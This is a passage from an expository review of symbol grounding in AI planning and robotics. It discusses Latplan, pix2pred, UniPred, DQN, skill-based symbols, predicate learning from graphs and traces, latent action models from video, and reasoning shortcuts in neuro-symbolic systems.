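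To measure stability, they encoded each of 100 pictures 100 times, with fresh noise each time, and calculated the variance of the bits. A bit that behaves like a fair coin has a variance of 0.25. On the digit puzzle with 100 bits, the average variance was 0.084 with the textbook loss, 0.0086 with the accidental sign change, and 0.0000037 with zero-suppression. The last two versions rebuilt the pictures equally well, with errors below 0.0001, so reconstruction error would not have revealed that zero-suppression was more than 2,000 times as stable.

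The penalty also reduced the number of bits in use. On the digit puzzle, the older autoencoder used all 1,000 available bits, while the zero-suppressed one used 68. Lights Out is a game in which pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off. On a 4 × 4 version, the zero-suppressed autoencoder used 16 of its 100 bits, the fewest that can describe 16 lights.

### What stability did for planning

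Asai and Kajino next tested whether steadier bits produced more plans. They gave the planner every legal transition, so that mistakes in learning the actions couldn't affect the result, and added strong random noise to the start and goal pictures. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 100, across five picture puzzles.

| Bits in the code | No penalty | Weak penalty (0.2) | Strong penalty (0.7) |
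|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 14 | 21 | 43 |
| 64 | 6 | 10 | 48 |
| 100 | 6 | 2 | 33 |

Without noise, the versions with no penalty and with the strong penalty solved all 100. The failures with noise occurred because the noisy start or goal picture had received a code with no usable connection to the rest of the graph. Lack of time was not the cause, since the searches finished in a fraction of a second.

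The strong penalty helped a great deal, but more than half of the noisy problems still went unsolved. With 100 bits, the weak penalty did worse than no penalty, which doesn't fit well with Asai and Kajino's claim that the method isn't sensitive to its settings. In a second test, where Latplan had to learn the transitions from examples, the strong penalty raised the score with 100 bits from 24 to 62.

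The later results are better overall, and the choice of prior matters less in them. Asai and colleagues tested their final system on 280 problems, including a 15-puzzle made from a photograph of a mandrill, stacks of blocks rendered in 3D, and Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes. With the best search method they tried, the system found valid plans for 256 problems when trained with the new prior and 248 with the old one. With noisy pictures, it found valid plans for 238 and 236. The old prior did slightly better on the mandrill puzzle.

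The gap is small partly because they trained each system with many combinations of settings and reported, for each puzzle, the combination that solved the most problems. Even an unstable system may have some settings in which its instability does little harm. Across all the combinations, the new prior greatly reduced the number of problems in which the planner searched everything it could reach and found no route to the goal. Stability seems to have made Latplan much easier to set up but improved its best results only a little.

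A plan counted as valid if a checking program, written separately for each puzzle, accepted the pictures. The check was necessary because the planner's guarantees apply only to the model Latplan learned, which may not match the puzzle.

### Are Latplan's bits grounded?

Asai and colleagues contrast Latplan with systems that only attach symbols supplied by people to their inputs. They call such systems parasitic, a term they credit to Taddeo and Floridi. The contrast is fair as far as categories go, because the loss compares pixels with pixels, and the same program, with different numerical settings, learned tiles, lights, blocks and boxes. The test in the colour game was whether people or the system drew the boundaries, and by that test Latplan generates its own propositions.

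Latplan's designers made many other choices, including the number of bits and the prior. They also required every learned action to take the same simple form, always setting certain bits to true and certain others to false. In effect, they assumed that the world changes in ways that such actions can describe. This requirement shapes the bits as well as the actions, because Latplan learns both together and the code adapts until simple actions can describe how it changes.

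Even so, clause (c) of the zero semantic commitment condition ought to allow these choices, because none of them is about tiles or lights. They are the same kind of resource as the unit of brightness in the clustering example.

The image pairs are a more serious difficulty. For most of the puzzles, Asai and colleagues wrote a program that picks an arrangement at random, makes a legal move and draws both pictures. That program contains the puzzle's rules in human terms. Latplan never receives the rules, but it receives the information that the two pictures are one move apart. A robot could collect similar pairs by acting and photographing the results, though it would probably see some positions much more often than others. Latplan needs an even sample, which Asai and colleagues acknowledge is hard to get outside a simulation.

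Uneven data can make Latplan fail. It did badly on a version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between pegs, even though that version has only 256 states. One suspected reason is that the smallest disk rarely appears near the top of the picture, so the autoencoder has few examples to learn from.

Choosing the settings by counting valid plans also brings in human knowledge, because the programs that checked the plans relied on a person's understanding of each puzzle. Taddeo and Floridi's objection to people checking a network's categories is stronger here than it was against clustering, because the check helped decide which trained network would supply the reported results.

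How Latplan fares under the Z condition therefore depends partly on how strictly one reads the condition. Taddeo and Floridi rejected Rosenstein and Cohen's robot in 2005 because a programmer had imposed its coordinate system, and by that standard Latplan fails before training starts. On a more reasonable reading, the bits, the prior and the form of the actions are acceptable, but the rule-based picture generator and the selection of settings by whether they produce valid plans are not. The Z condition also requires an agent that interacts with its environment, and Latplan learns only from a fixed set of picture pairs. A version that gathered its own pairs and chose its settings by how well it predicted the next picture would have a much better claim to meeting the condition.

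The bits are at least partly tied to their input. With the random number removed and the new prior in place, the same position usually gets the same code despite moderate noise. But Asai and colleagues warn that Latplan fails if someone rotates or shifts the digits on the tiles, or writes them in a very different style. A person would still recognise the same puzzle state in such images.

### From propositions to predicates

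A proposition describes one fixed fact, such as "block A is on block B". With four blocks there are 12 such facts, and with five there are 20. Latplan has to relearn its propositions from scratch when someone adds a block, because nothing connects a fact about one pair of blocks with the same fact about another pair.

A predicate such as on(x, y) solves this by applying a single test to any two blocks. Replacing x and y with particular objects produces a proposition. In 2019, Asai made a first-order version of the state autoencoder that learned unnamed predicates from scenes that another process had already divided into objects. The main Latplan system remained propositional, and Asai and colleagues still listed objects and predicates as future work in their full account of it. Research on propositional models also continues. *STRIPS-WM* (2026), for example, learns propositions and actions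 from images.

Most work on predicates has moved to robots, where researchers usually give the system a set of actions and study what information it needs to use them. One system, IVNTR, needs no language. It searches through possible patterns of effects, each specifying which actions make an unnamed property true, which make it false, and which leave it unchanged. It then trains a neural network to find a property in the data that fits the pattern.

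Suppose a robot can pick up a toy, put it in a box, and push the box with an empty hand. If the guess about a proposition is "picking makes it false, placing makes it true, pushing changes nothing", the network must output true before every pick and false after it, false before every placement and true after it, and the same value before and after every push. A network that learns whether the robot's hand is empty meets these requirements, even though nobody specified that property. If the guess is wrong, no property of the scene will fit, and the training error stays high. The drawback is that the number of possible guesses grows exponentially with the number of actions and objects.

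### Predicates proposed by a vision-language model

A vision-language model is a neural network trained on images and text together, so it can answer questions about an image. It has learned a large human vocabulary and can suggest in seconds that a robot cleaning a table might need to check whether the table is clear.

Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Predicates*, built a system called pix2pred on this idea. It learns from a handful of demonstrations, each a series of pictures with the name of the action performed between them. People also supply a short description of each object, such as "blue mop", and the predicates needed to state the goals. The system then proceeds as follows:

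1. The model looks at each demonstration and proposes facts in words, such as NoObjectsOnTop(table). The system replaces the particular objects with open places, which turns the facts into predicates. There are often more than 100.
2. For each picture, the system sends the model the predicate's name with the descriptions of the objects filled in, and asks whether it is true, false or unknown. It treats unknown as false, as Latplan's prior does in a softer form.
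3. A search program adds predicates one at a time, keeping those that best help a planner to reproduce the demonstrations efficiently.

Athalye and colleagues tested pix2pred on a four-legged Spot robot. After six demonstrations of cleaning tasks, it produced a correct plan in all 15 trials with new objects, rooms and goals. After ten demonstrations of operating a juicing machine, it did so in 10 of 15. A vision-language model that planned directly, with the same demonstrations but no predicates, produced correct plans in 11 of the cleaning trials and 5 of the juicing trials.

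The symbols in pix2pred inherit human meanings because their names are part of the questions the system puts to a model about an image. If someone renamed NoObjectsOnTop to z36, the planner would still work, but the question would become "is z36 true of this table?", and the model would have no basis for an answer. Renaming Latplan's bits, by contrast, would change nothing in its planner or encoder. In pix2pred, the link between symbol and picture depends on an English phrase that people grounded long ago. Floridi and colleagues criticise this dependence in language models, and it directly violates clause (b) of the Z condition.

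The search program chooses which of the model's proposed predicates to keep for the task. Given NextTo and Touching, for example, it can keep the one that the model labels more consistently and that is more useful for planning. In a simulated burger kitchen, pix2pred chose a HandEmpty predicate, which let it handle a situation missing from the demonstrations, where the robot started out already holding something. When Athalye and colleagues had the model select the predicates instead, it kept useful ones such as Cooked but added redundant ones such as Raw, and the system performed worse.

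Inheriting a word also doesn't guarantee that the system applies it correctly. The system treats NoObjectsOnTop as true whenever the model outputs "true", even if the table isn't clear. Athalye and colleagues inspected the failures by hand and found that every failure with the real robot came from the model assigning the wrong truth value to a predicate, not from the learned rules.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models*, reduced this dependence on names. Their system, UniPred, combines IVNTR's method with a language model. The language model makes the guesses about effects, and a small network learns from the demonstrations to recognise a property that fits each guess. The system sends the network's error to the language model, which revises the guess. After training, the small network determines whether a predicate is true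 without using its name.

| System | What people supply | Where the category comes from | What sets its truth value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latplan | Image pairs, number of bits, prior, form of the actions | Training on pixels | The encoder |
| pix2pred | Demonstrations, named actions, object descriptions, goal predicates | Words proposed by a vision-language model | The model's answer to a question containing the name |
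| UniPred | Demonstrations, named actions, object types, goal and fixed predicates | Effects proposed by a language model and corrected by training error | A small trained network |

UniPred started with human vocabulary from a language model and used data to correct it. On four simulated tasks, it solved 94.2% of new problems. That figure fell to 25% when Wang and colleagues used the language model's first proposal without refining it.

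Wang and colleagues also found that a search without words produces predicates that work about as well, so the usefulness of UniPred's predicates can't come mainly from meaning inherited from language. On photographs of a table-cleaning task, UniPred found correct plans for 92% of new problems. IVNTR, which uses no language model to propose predicates, reached 90% after Wang and colleagues gave it their improved method of selecting them. On a task of retrieving objects from clutter, UniPred scored 98% and IVNTR 96%. The language model mainly saved time. On a simulated task with tools, UniPred learned in a little over three hours, while IVNTR took twelve and a half.

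From the same photographs, pix2pred failed to propose HandEmpty, which people had supplied in its own cleaning test, and couldn't learn a reliable model. Even when Wang and colleagues gave it a correct list of predicates, it solved only 33% of the new table-cleaning problems, because the vision-language model often assigned them the wrong truth values. They note that the complete systems being compared differ in more than how they invent predicates. The comparison also relied on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so the gap may be different with newer models.

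UniPred is still far from the independence that Latplan was meant to have. People name its actions, and the language model can learn from a name like PickToyFromTable that there are toys, that they can be on a table, and that picking removes them. IVNTR doesn't use such hints, but it is also given its actions, and each predicate it invents is a property that those actions change or leave alone.

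## Action symbols supplied by a simulator and action symbols learned from data

Like IVNTR, many systems start from a list of actions that people supply. One of the best known is DQN, which Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2015. It learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. A simulator called the Arcade Learning Environment runs the games and accepts at most 18 commands: eight joystick directions or none, each with or without the fire button. DQN's neural network takes in recent screen images and estimates, for each command, the future score if the player gives that command now. After training, DQN nearly always gives the command with the highest estimate.

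### Does DQN avoid symbol grounding?

Asai and colleagues claim, in a short passage comparing DQN with Latplan, that DQN avoids symbol grounding. Written out as an argument, the claim has four steps:

1. Grounding a symbol means assigning a referent to it.
2. DQN works directly on images, so it has no state symbols that need referents.
3. DQN does use action symbols, but they come from the simulator, which already determines what each one does.
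4. So DQN has no symbols that it needs to ground.

The simulator determines what happens when DQN outputs a label. If DQN outputs the label for "right", the simulated joystick moves right without anyone having to interpret the label. The riding school's database has no such link between "horse" and horses. But DQN did nothing to create the link between its labels and the joystick's movements. If someone shuffled the list of commands before training, DQN would learn to play just as well with its outputs in a different order.

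People also chose the list of actions. They gave the joystick eight directions rather than sixteen, and DQN can't add a ninth or merge two of them. The argument therefore supports the word "avoids" but not "solves".

The labels also name button presses, which are much easier to label than what the presses accomplish. The fire button shoots in *Space Invaders* and launches the ball in *Breakout*. No label on the list means "open the door". In a game with a locked door, a player might need dozens of presses to fetch the key and open the door, and the presses would differ each time. A symbol for opening the door would have to cover all the sequences of presses that open it and exclude those that leave it shut. This is Harnad's problem with horses, applied to actions instead of things. DQN can do without such a symbol because it learns from the score.

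DQN's commands aren't symbols by Harnad's strict definition, because DQN gives them one at a time and never combines them into a statement or a plan. DQN therefore avoids the grounding problem, as a thermostat does, because it has no symbols to ground. But it also has no description of when an action is possible or what the action changes, so it has nothing to pass to a planner. Asai and colleagues add that such agents need a carefully designed reward, and may need millions or billions of interactions with the simulator when rewards are rare.

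An action label can be tied to the world by what happens when an agent uses it, or by a description of its preconditions and effects. DQN's labels are tied to the world only through use, while Latplan's have only descriptions because Latplan has no way to carry out an action.

### State symbols from given skills

*From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) shows how an agent that can already act can determine which facts to represent with symbols. The paper starts with a robot that has *skills*, such as approaching a key or turning it in a lock. Each skill has a control program, an *initiation set* (the states in which the program can start) and a stopping condition. A state is the complete list of low-level readings, which can be very long for a real robot.

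Konidaris and colleagues define a propositional symbol as a name for a set of such states, together with a test that the robot can run to check whether its present state belongs to the set. The symbol AtTable13, for example, names all the states in which the robot counts as being at a certain table. The robot cannot determine from its sensors where the boundary of this set lies or whether to draw one, and in most earlier systems a designer made both decisions.

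Their answer is to derive the boundaries from the skills. Suppose that a robot starts somewhere in a set of states Z and has to run skill 1 and then skill 2. Let I₁ and I₂ be the initiation sets of the two skills, and let Z₁ be the set of states in which the robot might find itself after running skill 1 from Z. The robot is certain to be able to run both skills exactly when

Z ⊆ I₁ and Z₁ ⊆ I₂

where ⊆ means "lies entirely within". A longer plan adds one condition for each further skill.

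Suppose a robot is in a corridor where a key lies 2 metres from the left-hand wall. The skill "go to the key" can start anywhere and always stops between 1.9 and 2.1 metres from that wall. The skill "pick up the key" can start anywhere between 1.5 and 2.5 metres. The first skill's stopping range lies within the second skill's starting range, so the robot can always pick up the key after going to it. If "go to the key" could stop anywhere between 1 and 3 metres, the two ranges would still overlap, but the plan could fail. The planner needs a symbol for the range from 1.5 to 2.5 metres because "pick up the key" depends on it, but not for the colour of the wall, which affects neither skill.

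The first theorem of Konidaris and colleagues is that a robot can judge whether any plan will run if it can represent each skill's initiation set and compute where each skill leads. They argue that these abilities are also necessary, a result they had announced in 2014 in *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning*. Any other correct test would have to accept and reject exactly the same plans. The robot therefore needs to draw certain distinctions, but any set of symbols that can express them would work equally well.

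Computing where a skill leads can be arbitrarily hard, so the practical results cover a simple type of skill, which moves some state variables into a target range, wherever they started, and leaves the others unchanged. For example, picking up a cup changes the readings for the hand and the cup but not the door. Konidaris and colleagues group the variables that always change together and create a proposition for each group's possible outcomes. They write each skill's preconditions and effects in terms of these propositions and pass the result to an ordinary planner.

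Their second theorem is that, if a skill meets the condition exactly, the propositions true after it runs describe exactly the states the robot could be in. If the skill meets only a weaker version of the condition, the description may be too broad, but it can still be used to determine correctly which plans will run. A skill like "walk through the door you are facing" meets neither version, because the room it leads to depends on where the robot starts. Splitting it into one skill per door fixes this.

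These guarantees are strong, but they are relative to the skills and assume that the initiation and effect sets are correct. A real robot has to estimate those sets from trials. The number of propositions can also grow exponentially in bad cases. Konidaris and colleagues nevertheless got a probabilistic version to work on a mobile robot with an arm. From camera-like depth data, map positions and joint angles, the robot learned a symbol for an open cupboard door, which it needed to judge whether it could pick up the bottle inside.

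If the skills change, the symbols have to change too. If the robot in the corridor had a longer arm, the states from which it could pick up the key would cover more of the floor. Konidaris (2015), in *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop*, uses this dependence to build a hierarchy. The agent builds symbols from its skills, learns broader skills in terms of those symbols, and then builds new symbols again, so that both become more abstract at every level. In *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025), the system instead starts by learning symbols from raw demonstrations, then uses them to learn the skills.

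These symbols get their meaning from action, as do those of Taddeo and Floridi's robot FOTOC, but unlike FOTOC's they can be wrong in a way that matters to the robot's task. If the robot's test classifies the bottle as within reach and the grasping program then can't start, the robot has evidence that it misapplied the symbol. This answers much of Bielecka's complaint about misrepresentation, although people usually still supply the skills and the goals.

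### Predicates from a graph of transitions

Bonet and Geffner (2019), in *Learning First-Order Symbolic Representations for Planning*, used no sensor data. Their program's input is a graph in which each node is a state and each arrow is a possible transition, labelled with a type of action such as "pick" or "drop". The nodes include no description of the states. The program has to find objects, predicates and action rules that would generate a graph with exactly the same structure.

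A room with two lamps would produce a graph with four nodes arranged in a square and arrows in both directions along each side. Four of the arrows are labelled "on" and four are labelled "off". One node has two "on" arrows leaving it, the opposite node has two "off" arrows, and the other two nodes have one of each. The model needs two objects and one predicate, lit(x). The action on(x) requires lit(x) to be false and makes it true, and off(x) does the reverse. The program could recover this structure even if the labels were "a" and "b", though it couldn't tell that the objects were lamps. A predicate dark(x), true whenever lit(x) is false, would fit equally well.

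Bonet and Geffner turned the search into a large logical formula and gave it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make such a formula true. They set small limits on the number of objects, predicates and arguments, and tried a random tenth of the combinations within those limits. For the Towers of Hanoi with three disks and three pegs, the graph had 27 states and a single action label, so the labels carried no information beyond which states were neighbours. Only one of the 639 combinations they tried gave a solution, after 28 minutes. That solution also passed tests with four disks and with four pegs.

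A model could fit the graph without finding a general rule. For an agent moving around a 4 × 3 grid with four action labels, 229 combinations produced a model that fitted the graph. Of these, 78 passed the tests on other grids, 141 failed, and 10 didn't finish in time. The grid has only 12 states, so it rules out few models.

The learned predicates don't always match human ones. People usually describe stacks of blocks with three predicates: a block is clear, is on the table, or is on another block. One learned model used only two. The unusual one took two blocks, x and y, and meant that x wasn't on y if they were different blocks, or that x wasn't on the table if they were the same block. The program only numbered its predicates, and Bonet and Geffner named this one Ntable-OR-Non after inspecting the rules.

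Bonet and Geffner had first tried to learn propositions, as Latplan does, by looking for the fewest variables or the fewest changes. This produced compact binary codes, which they considered meaningless. Predicates worked better because the same few relations had to explain many actions on many objects. That is a good reason to prefer predicates, but it concerns how well the symbols fit together. They left the problem of connecting the symbols to images for future work. To use their model on a real puzzle, someone would have to say which node each camera image belongs to.

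### How much an action label gives away

Later work found much faster ways to recover predicates, at first by putting more information into the labels. *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2024) introduced SIFT, which needs only sequences of executed actions with their arguments, such as move(A, B) for a move from cell A to cell B. SIFT tests guesses about which arguments of which actions affect a hidden predicate. It assumes that actions never make something true when it is already true, or false when it is already false.

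SIFT can use the sequence move(A, B), move(B, C), move(C, B) to test guesses about how a move affects a predicate. One guess is that a move makes the predicate true of the cell entered and false of the cell left. The predicate then becomes true of B, then false, then true again, which is consistent, and it turns out to mean "the agent is here". Another guess is that only entering a cell affects the predicate. The last move would then make it true of B when it was already true, which violates SIFT's assumption, so SIFT rejects the guess. Gösgens and colleagues tested SIFT on puzzles with hundreds of thousands of states and transitions, and showed that it finds a correct model if the sequences are rich enough.

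The action arguments already give the learner a lot of information, though. A person playing the 8-puzzle needs only the four commands up, down, left and right. In SIFT's format, an action must name the tile, the square it leaves and the square it enters. With eight tiles and 24 ordered pairs of neighbouring squares, that makes 192 actions. Whoever writes them down has already divided the puzzle into tiles and squares. *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (2025) therefore allows bare labels such as "up", but its algorithm, SYNTH, needs observations of the predicates that describe the state.

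*Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2026) describes what a learner needs in the cases in between. Its main example is an agent that carries packages around a grid. The table lists what the paper's algorithms must observe, for each of three sets of labels, to guarantee a correct model.

| Action labels | What the learner must also observe |
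|---|---|
| "Move to cell c", "pick up package o", "drop" | Nothing |
| "Right", "up" and so on, "pick up package o", "drop" | The agent's cell, and which cells are neighbours in each direction |
| "Right", "up" and so on, "pick up", "drop" | The same, plus any package in the agent's cell, with at most one package per cell |

When the labels are less detailed, someone has to supply more of the state. Another algorithm might need less of it, but the trade-off shows how little information joystick commands contain. DQN receives labels like those in the bottom row, which specify what the agent can do at each step but describe almost nothing about the scene.

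### What each system receives and what it generates

Asai and colleagues compared Latplan with earlier planning systems by the types of symbol each one needs and generates. The following rows from their comparison include a 2007 system by Yang and colleagues, which learns only the rules for actions that people have already named, and a 2018 system by Aineto and colleagues, which generates action symbols from predicates. A state label is an arbitrary name for a whole state, like a node in Bonet and Geffner's graph.

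| System | Symbols it receives | Symbols it generates |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2007 | State labels, propositions, predicates, actions | None |
| Aineto and colleagues, 2018 | State labels, propositions, predicates | Actions |
| Bonet and Geffner | State labels, actions | Propositions, predicates |
| Konidaris and colleagues | Actions | Propositions |
| Latplan | None | Propositions, actions |

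DQN doesn't appear in the comparison. In these terms it receives actions and generates nothing.

The original comparison also has columns for grounding, which list Bonet and Geffner as having grounded their propositions and predicates, although they said they had left that for later. The disagreement arises because Asai and colleagues define a referent loosely enough to include a function that returns true for some node numbers and false for others. Bonet and Geffner, who cite Harnad, meant a connection to something like an image. The columns on generation are more informative because they show where the categories came from and don't depend on what counts as a referent.

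### Latplan's action autoencoder

Latplan has to generate action symbols because its image pairs come without any. The basic mechanism, which Asai and colleagues call an action autoencoder, is simple. The state autoencoder has already turned the two pictures into strings of bits, z⁰ for the state before the move and z¹ for the state after it. Training then repeats three steps:

1. An encoder receives both strings and selects one label from a fixed number of labels. It outputs the label as a *one-hot* list, in which one entry is 1 and all the others are 0.
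2. A decoder receives the label and z⁰, but not z¹, and predicts z¹.
3. Training adjusts both networks to make the prediction closer to the real z¹.

Because the decoder already has the first state, the label needs to encode only what changed. There are far fewer labels than transitions, so the encoder has to give many transitions the same label. For example, the second bit changes from 0 to 1 in both 00 → 01 and 10 → 11, so these transitions can share a label. Each label comes to stand for a class of changes that nobody defined in advance.

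The designer sets the maximum number of labels. If it is too low, the prediction error never falls to zero. Training tends to leave surplus labels unused, and Latplan deletes them afterwards.

In this first design, the decoder has access to z⁰, so it can treat the same label differently in different states. One label could stand for sliding a tile up in some positions and left in others, and the predictions would still be perfect. Such a label would violate Harnad's requirement that a symbol keep its interpretation in every combination. Asai and colleagues also tried to translate the decoder into planning rules, but the resulting files were too large for modern planners to process.

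Later versions of Latplan avoid both problems by giving every action fixed effects. They also add a network that uses only the first state to predict which action labels are possible. The encoder has access to the outcome, so it can identify the action that happened. The added network doesn't, so in a state that allows three moves, its best prediction is a probability of one third for each. Training pulls the two predictions together, which teaches Latplan to distinguish the action that happened from the others that were possible, a distinction that a record of changes alone would miss.

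Latplan still can't act, because its action labels, such as a4, have explicit preconditions and effects but no connection to a motor or a joystick. This hardly matters for a puzzle, since a series of pictures is already a solution. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that someone would have to connect each learned action to movements before a robot could use it.

### Latent actions from video

Robotics now uses the same idea for a different purpose. Video of people and machines doing things is abundant, but *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) explains that video often doesn't specify the action that caused what it shows. A *latent action model* tries to infer the missing actions from the frames.

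LAPO, which Schmidt and Jiang introduced in 2023, works much like Latplan's action autoencoder. An *inverse dynamics model* takes two successive frames, o and o′, and outputs a latent action z. A *forward dynamics model* takes o and z and predicts o′. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and real frames. The latent action has limited capacity so that the inverse model can't copy the whole second frame into it. Genie, which Bruce and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses latent actions to turn video into environments that a user can control.

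To get a working agent, researchers usually train the latent action model on unlabelled video, then train a second network to predict the latent action from the current frame, and finally use a small number of recordings with known commands to translate latent actions into real ones. So even this method needs some true labels, which provide the connection to the motors that Latplan lacks.

Latent actions can closely match the true ones when the agent causes nearly everything that changes on the screen. Ordinary video also contains changes the agent doesn't cause, such as those from passing cars, other people and a shaking camera. The training objective rewards accurate prediction of the next frame regardless of what caused the change, so latent actions can encode these changes too.

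### Control or background motion?

Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, studied a simplified model in which every network is linear, meaning it only multiplies and adds. They found that this model is closely related to principal component analysis, a standard method that summarises data by the directions in which it varies most. If background changes vary more than the changes the agent causes, the latent action can capture the background first.

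Suppose that a latent action can carry only one number. A robot arm's movements contribute a variance of 4 to the image, and cars behind it independently contribute 9. Encoding the arm leaves an error of 9, while encoding the cars leaves an error of 4, so training favours the cars. As with the four photographs in the clustering example, the wrong category results because it reduces the error most, not because anyone chose it.

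Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, proved a related result for linear models. The forward model has to predict the whole second frame, including its new background, from only the first frame and the latent action. The first frame doesn't contain the new background, so that information must come through the latent action. If the background varies enough, every solution that minimises the prediction error has background information in its latent action, so more training can't remove it.

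They then looked for the leak in LAPA, a larger, nonlinear latent action model for robots. They used pairs of recordings that showed different robot bodies, one real and one simulated, making the same movement. They gave the inverse model the first frame with the original robot and the second frame with the altered one, then gave the forward model the resulting latent action and the original first frame. If the latent action contained only the movement, the forward model should have predicted the original robot after the movement.

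Instead, it looked like the altered robot. Lee and colleagues measured the match in decibels, a scale on which a drop of 10 means ten times the squared error. The match with the original robot's next frame was 7.3 decibels worse than in normal use, or more than five times the squared error. The match with the altered robot's next frame was only 1.9 decibels worse than when the model received altered frames throughout. These figures show that the latent action carried the appearance of the second frame and that the forward model copied it. They don't measure the harm in ordinary use, because robots don't change bodies between frames in real video.

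The amount of interference depends on how often the background changes and how strongly the image representation responds to those changes. Designers can do little about the background in an existing video, but they can choose the representation. Lee and colleagues compared models that worked on raw pixels with models that worked on the output of DINOv2, an existing vision network. With DINOv2, the model's attention fell on the parts of the image that mattered for handling objects.

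### How many true labels it takes

Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, measured how much distractors harm latent action learning and tried to reduce the harm. They used 5,000 recordings of each of four simulated bodies, including a running cheetah and a walking humanoid. To add distractors, they played videos in the background, shook the camera and changed the body's colour. They then tested whether a linear formula could recover the true motor commands from the latent actions.

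LAPO did worse than an agent that never used the unlabelled video and only imitated the few labelled recordings. Nikulin and colleagues then built a new version, LAOM, whose latent actions were eight times better by the linear test. They compared frames further apart, which doubled the quality, and predicted a compressed description of the next frame instead of its pixels. They also enlarged the latent action from 128 numbers to 8,192, which improved the quality by another factor of two and a half.

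Nikulin and colleagues also dropped the step that turned latent actions into discrete codes, because it lowered the latent actions' quality even without distractions. These changes made the latent action more informative but less like a symbol, since it was now a list of 8,192 continuous numbers instead of a discrete token. They point out that most of what the list describes has little to do with the agent's actions. The linear test can recover the true command from the list, but an agent still has to learn to predict the entire list. This may be why LAOM's agents performed at most twice as well as LAPO's, and not much better than simple imitation.

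True labels helped much more when Nikulin and colleagues used them earlier. The usual three-stage method uses labels only in the last stage, but they also used the same labels to train the latent action model, adding the requirement that a linear formula predict the true command from the latent action. With labels for 128 recordings, about 2.5% of the data, the average score rose roughly fourfold, to 0.44. An agent trained by imitation with the true commands for every recording scores 1.

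The labels also made small latent actions usable. Cutting the latent action from 8,192 numbers to 64 reduced performance by 63% without labels in training, but by only 16% with them. A few labelled examples seem to direct the limited capacity towards the agent's own movements.

This only partly solves the problem. The score of 0.44 is less than half of what full labelling achieves, and Nikulin and colleagues used the true commands to help choose the settings for the latent action models. A team working from internet video wouldn't have those commands. The researchers could also still reconstruct the background videos from the model's internal representation of the frames. When they trained on three bodies and then moved to the fourth, labels helped the latent action model, but it did no better than a model trained from scratch to imitate the fourth body's few labelled recordings.

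*Segment to Focus* (2026) points out that using labels from the start also gives up some of the appeal of latent actions, and looks for a fix that needs no true commands while the latent action model is training. *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025) first divides the video into objects, then infers latent actions from the objects instead of the whole frame. Harnad's zebra example also requires dividing the scene into objects first. But this division doesn't by itself identify the agent. A passing car is also an object, and it moves without any command from the robot.

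Some newer models apply an action from one scene to another. In *One Prior, Two Dynamics* (2026), a model based on a video generator infers latent actions from one video and uses them to produce a new video from a different starting image. This is a harder test than predicting the next frame of the same video, where copying the background lowers the error. If a latent action for "move the arm left" also encoded the old background, it would reproduce part of that background in the new scene instead of only moving the arm.

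## When training does not settle what a symbol means

In ordinary video, more training can't remove the background from a latent action, because the training objective rewards keeping it there. In other systems, several meanings for the same internal variable score equally well on the objective, so training doesn't favour the one that people have in mind.

Researchers treat this as a question of *identifiability*. A learned variable is identifiable if the data and the training objective leave only one meaning for it, apart from harmless renaming. In the room with two lamps, a predicate for "lit" and a predicate for "dark" fit equally well, but anyone who has one can get the other by reversing it, so the choice doesn't matter. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) gives the usual definition for variables that are numbers:

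Z_j = ψ_j(Z*_π(j))

Z* stands for the true variables that produced the data, and Z for the learned ones. The definition allows the learned variables to come in a different order, π, and each to be a reversible function ψ_j of one true variable. Suppose the true variables are a room's temperature in Celsius and its brightness. A system whose first variable is brightness and whose second is temperature in Fahrenheit has identified both. A system that learns the sum and difference of the two has not, although anyone who knew this could calculate the true values. In a weaker version of the definition, the system need only recover groups of variables, so an object's two coordinates may be mixed with each other but not with its colour.

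*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that identifiability concerns what someone can recover from the evidence, not what exists.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

The clearest cases come from neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. In a typical system, a neural network called the *concept extractor* turns an image into concepts, such as which digit it shows. An *inference layer* then applies human-written rules to these concepts to produce a final answer, the label. People usually provide the correct labels for training but not the correct concepts, which are expensive to annotate. The rules may contain the words "pedestrian" and "red light", but the network must learn from the labels alone which images each word applies to.

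Sometimes the network predicts the right labels from the wrong concepts. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call this a *reasoning shortcut* and give an example with images of handwritten digits. The system has the rule of addition and reads each image separately, but its training data contain only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The network could learn to read the digits correctly, but it could also learn to read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. The system would then calculate 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, and both answers would be right.

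Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 readings fit the two sums, and only one is intended. More data solves the problem here. If the training data also include 5 + 5 = 10, the network has to read 5 as 5, and therefore 4 as 4. An example of 5 + 3 = 8 then determines 3, and therefore 2.

In other tasks, more data doesn't help. Suppose a self-driving car has to stop exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light, and its network applies "pedestrian" to red lights and "red light" to pedestrians. When both are present, or neither, the swap changes nothing. When only one is present, the network classifies it as the other, but the car has to stop either way. Even training on every possible combination wouldn't expose the mistake, because the car always acts correctly, and photographs of pedestrians and of red lights all have the same label, "stop". The mistake starts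 to matter when someone uses the concepts for another purpose.

Marconato and colleagues describe a similar case in a game. The agent must avoid lava and reach a pickaxe and a gem before going to a door. The reward is the same whichever object it collects first, so the agent can swap the symbols "pickaxe" and "gem" without losing reward.

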